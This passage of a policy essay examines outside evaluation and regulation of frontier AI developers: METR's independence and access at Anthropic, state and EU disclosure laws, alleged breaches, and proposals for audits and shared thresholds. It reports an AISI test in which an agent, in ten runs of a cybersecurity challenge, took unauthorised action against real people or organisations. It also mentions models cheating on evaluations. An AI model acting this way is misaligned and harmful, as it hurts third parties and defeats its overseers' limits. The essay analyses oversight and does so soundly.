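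Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, too small, and powerless because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would exclude people with much weaker ties than some of these. METR's public questioning in November of whether Anthropic had stayed below its own threshold partly counters this argument. But Gyges is right that METR lacked the authority to make Anthropic act, even though it could tell the public that a threshold might have been crossed.

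Anthropic has since improved its terms for outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company hardware and a workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still decide how long the arrangement lasts. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had not done so for the August report.

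OpenAI has named no outside tester for some verdicts, including those on self-improvement in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cards. Self-improvement is also the area where outsiders most need internal records.

Developers have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Anthropic says that parts of its evidence could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. METR agrees that companies should be able to check reports for accidental leaks. Testers can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Because of this risk, a developer can fairly require secure facilities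 before handing over a dangerous model, but the risk doesn't justify restricting what a tester may write afterwards.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act legally require some disclosures that were previously voluntary. None requires a regulator to agree, before a release, with the developer's judgment about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

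| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; with each new frontier model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Similar to California's | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
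| Sent only to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents |
| Check on the verdict | None required | None required | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

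California's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports, and only the attorney general can seek fines.

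SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would probably not break this rule by honestly running a poor test and concluding that its model is safe, but it might well break it by hiding a test in which the model crossed the threshold. The rule could be enforced only if somebody found out about the hidden test, most likely through a whistleblower, whom the law protects.

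New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act is much closer to California's. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which may eventually give New York more expertise in reading their reports. Neither state requires a developer to use outside testers.

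The EU goes further. A company that signs the Code of Practice must normally send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a full report on a model by the time it goes on the market, including why the company considers the risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It therefore has both the evidence and the power to reject a company's judgment that the risk is acceptable. But it doesn't have to use that power, and most of what it receives stays confidential, so the public may learn little even after a close review.

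### Alleged breaches and the US government's role

Under California's SB 53, a developer can break the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying those safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group later complained about the missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra, which led to a similar disagreement about what OpenAI had promised.

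Both disputes show a weakness in this kind of law. It holds companies to their own frameworks, so a company that writes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. A prosecutor could much more easily show that OpenAI had failed to publish a promised report than that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while outside experts' lowest estimate for the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack was $4 million.

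The US government can also influence releases through export controls. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with an export order, and R&D World mentions a government export-control directive in its account of OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was limited to "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026. That doesn't establish that officials set the terms of the preview, and OpenAI also had its own reasons for them. Export controls concern who may receive a technology, so an official can restrict a model's customers without examining whether the developer correctly judged the model to be above or below a threshold.

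Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge like this makes outside access more likely, but the details in the table of METR's terms matter more, because a company could keep the pledge by showing one report to one friendly evaluator.

### Proposals for audits and shared thresholds

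Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give embedded outsiders continuing access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Unlike the outsiders in Anthropic's arrangement, bank supervisors can't be dismissed by the bank and can order it to change.

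SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Even without new science, auditors could use a company's records to confirm that it ran every test it had promised, set its cut-offs before seeing the scores, tested the version it released and reported all the results. They could also read the full Safeguards Report for Astra and use OpenAI's records to check how quickly it bans accounts that keep trying jailbreaks.

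It is harder to establish whether the model is dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor who signs off on a company's safety claim may only add a second opaque judgement to the company's own. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence more transparent so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

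This is a strong objection to certifying a model as "safe", but a weaker one to auditing the facts. For example, the May review of Anthropic's staff survey found a miscounted answer, which didn't require a mature science of catastrophic risk. Auditors could report separately on whether the company followed its procedure, whether its evidence supports its verdict, and what the auditors themselves believe. METR already does something like this when it agrees with a conclusion but rejects the argument for it.

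Auditors also need a standard that the audited company didn't write. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds, which could help provide one. Companies' thresholds and baselines currently differ too much for an auditor to compare their verdicts directly. A common definition would make that possible, and a company would find it harder to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival with looser rules.

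Agreeing on a definition wouldn't guarantee a good one. Companies might settle on whatever the least cautious of them would accept, or on words as vague as OpenAI's "many" and "hardened". Without shared rules for elicitation, the number of attempts, and what to do when a model cheats, each company could also still reach the conclusion it prefers under the same threshold. For example, METR estimated Sol's time horizon as either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, using the same tasks for both figures.
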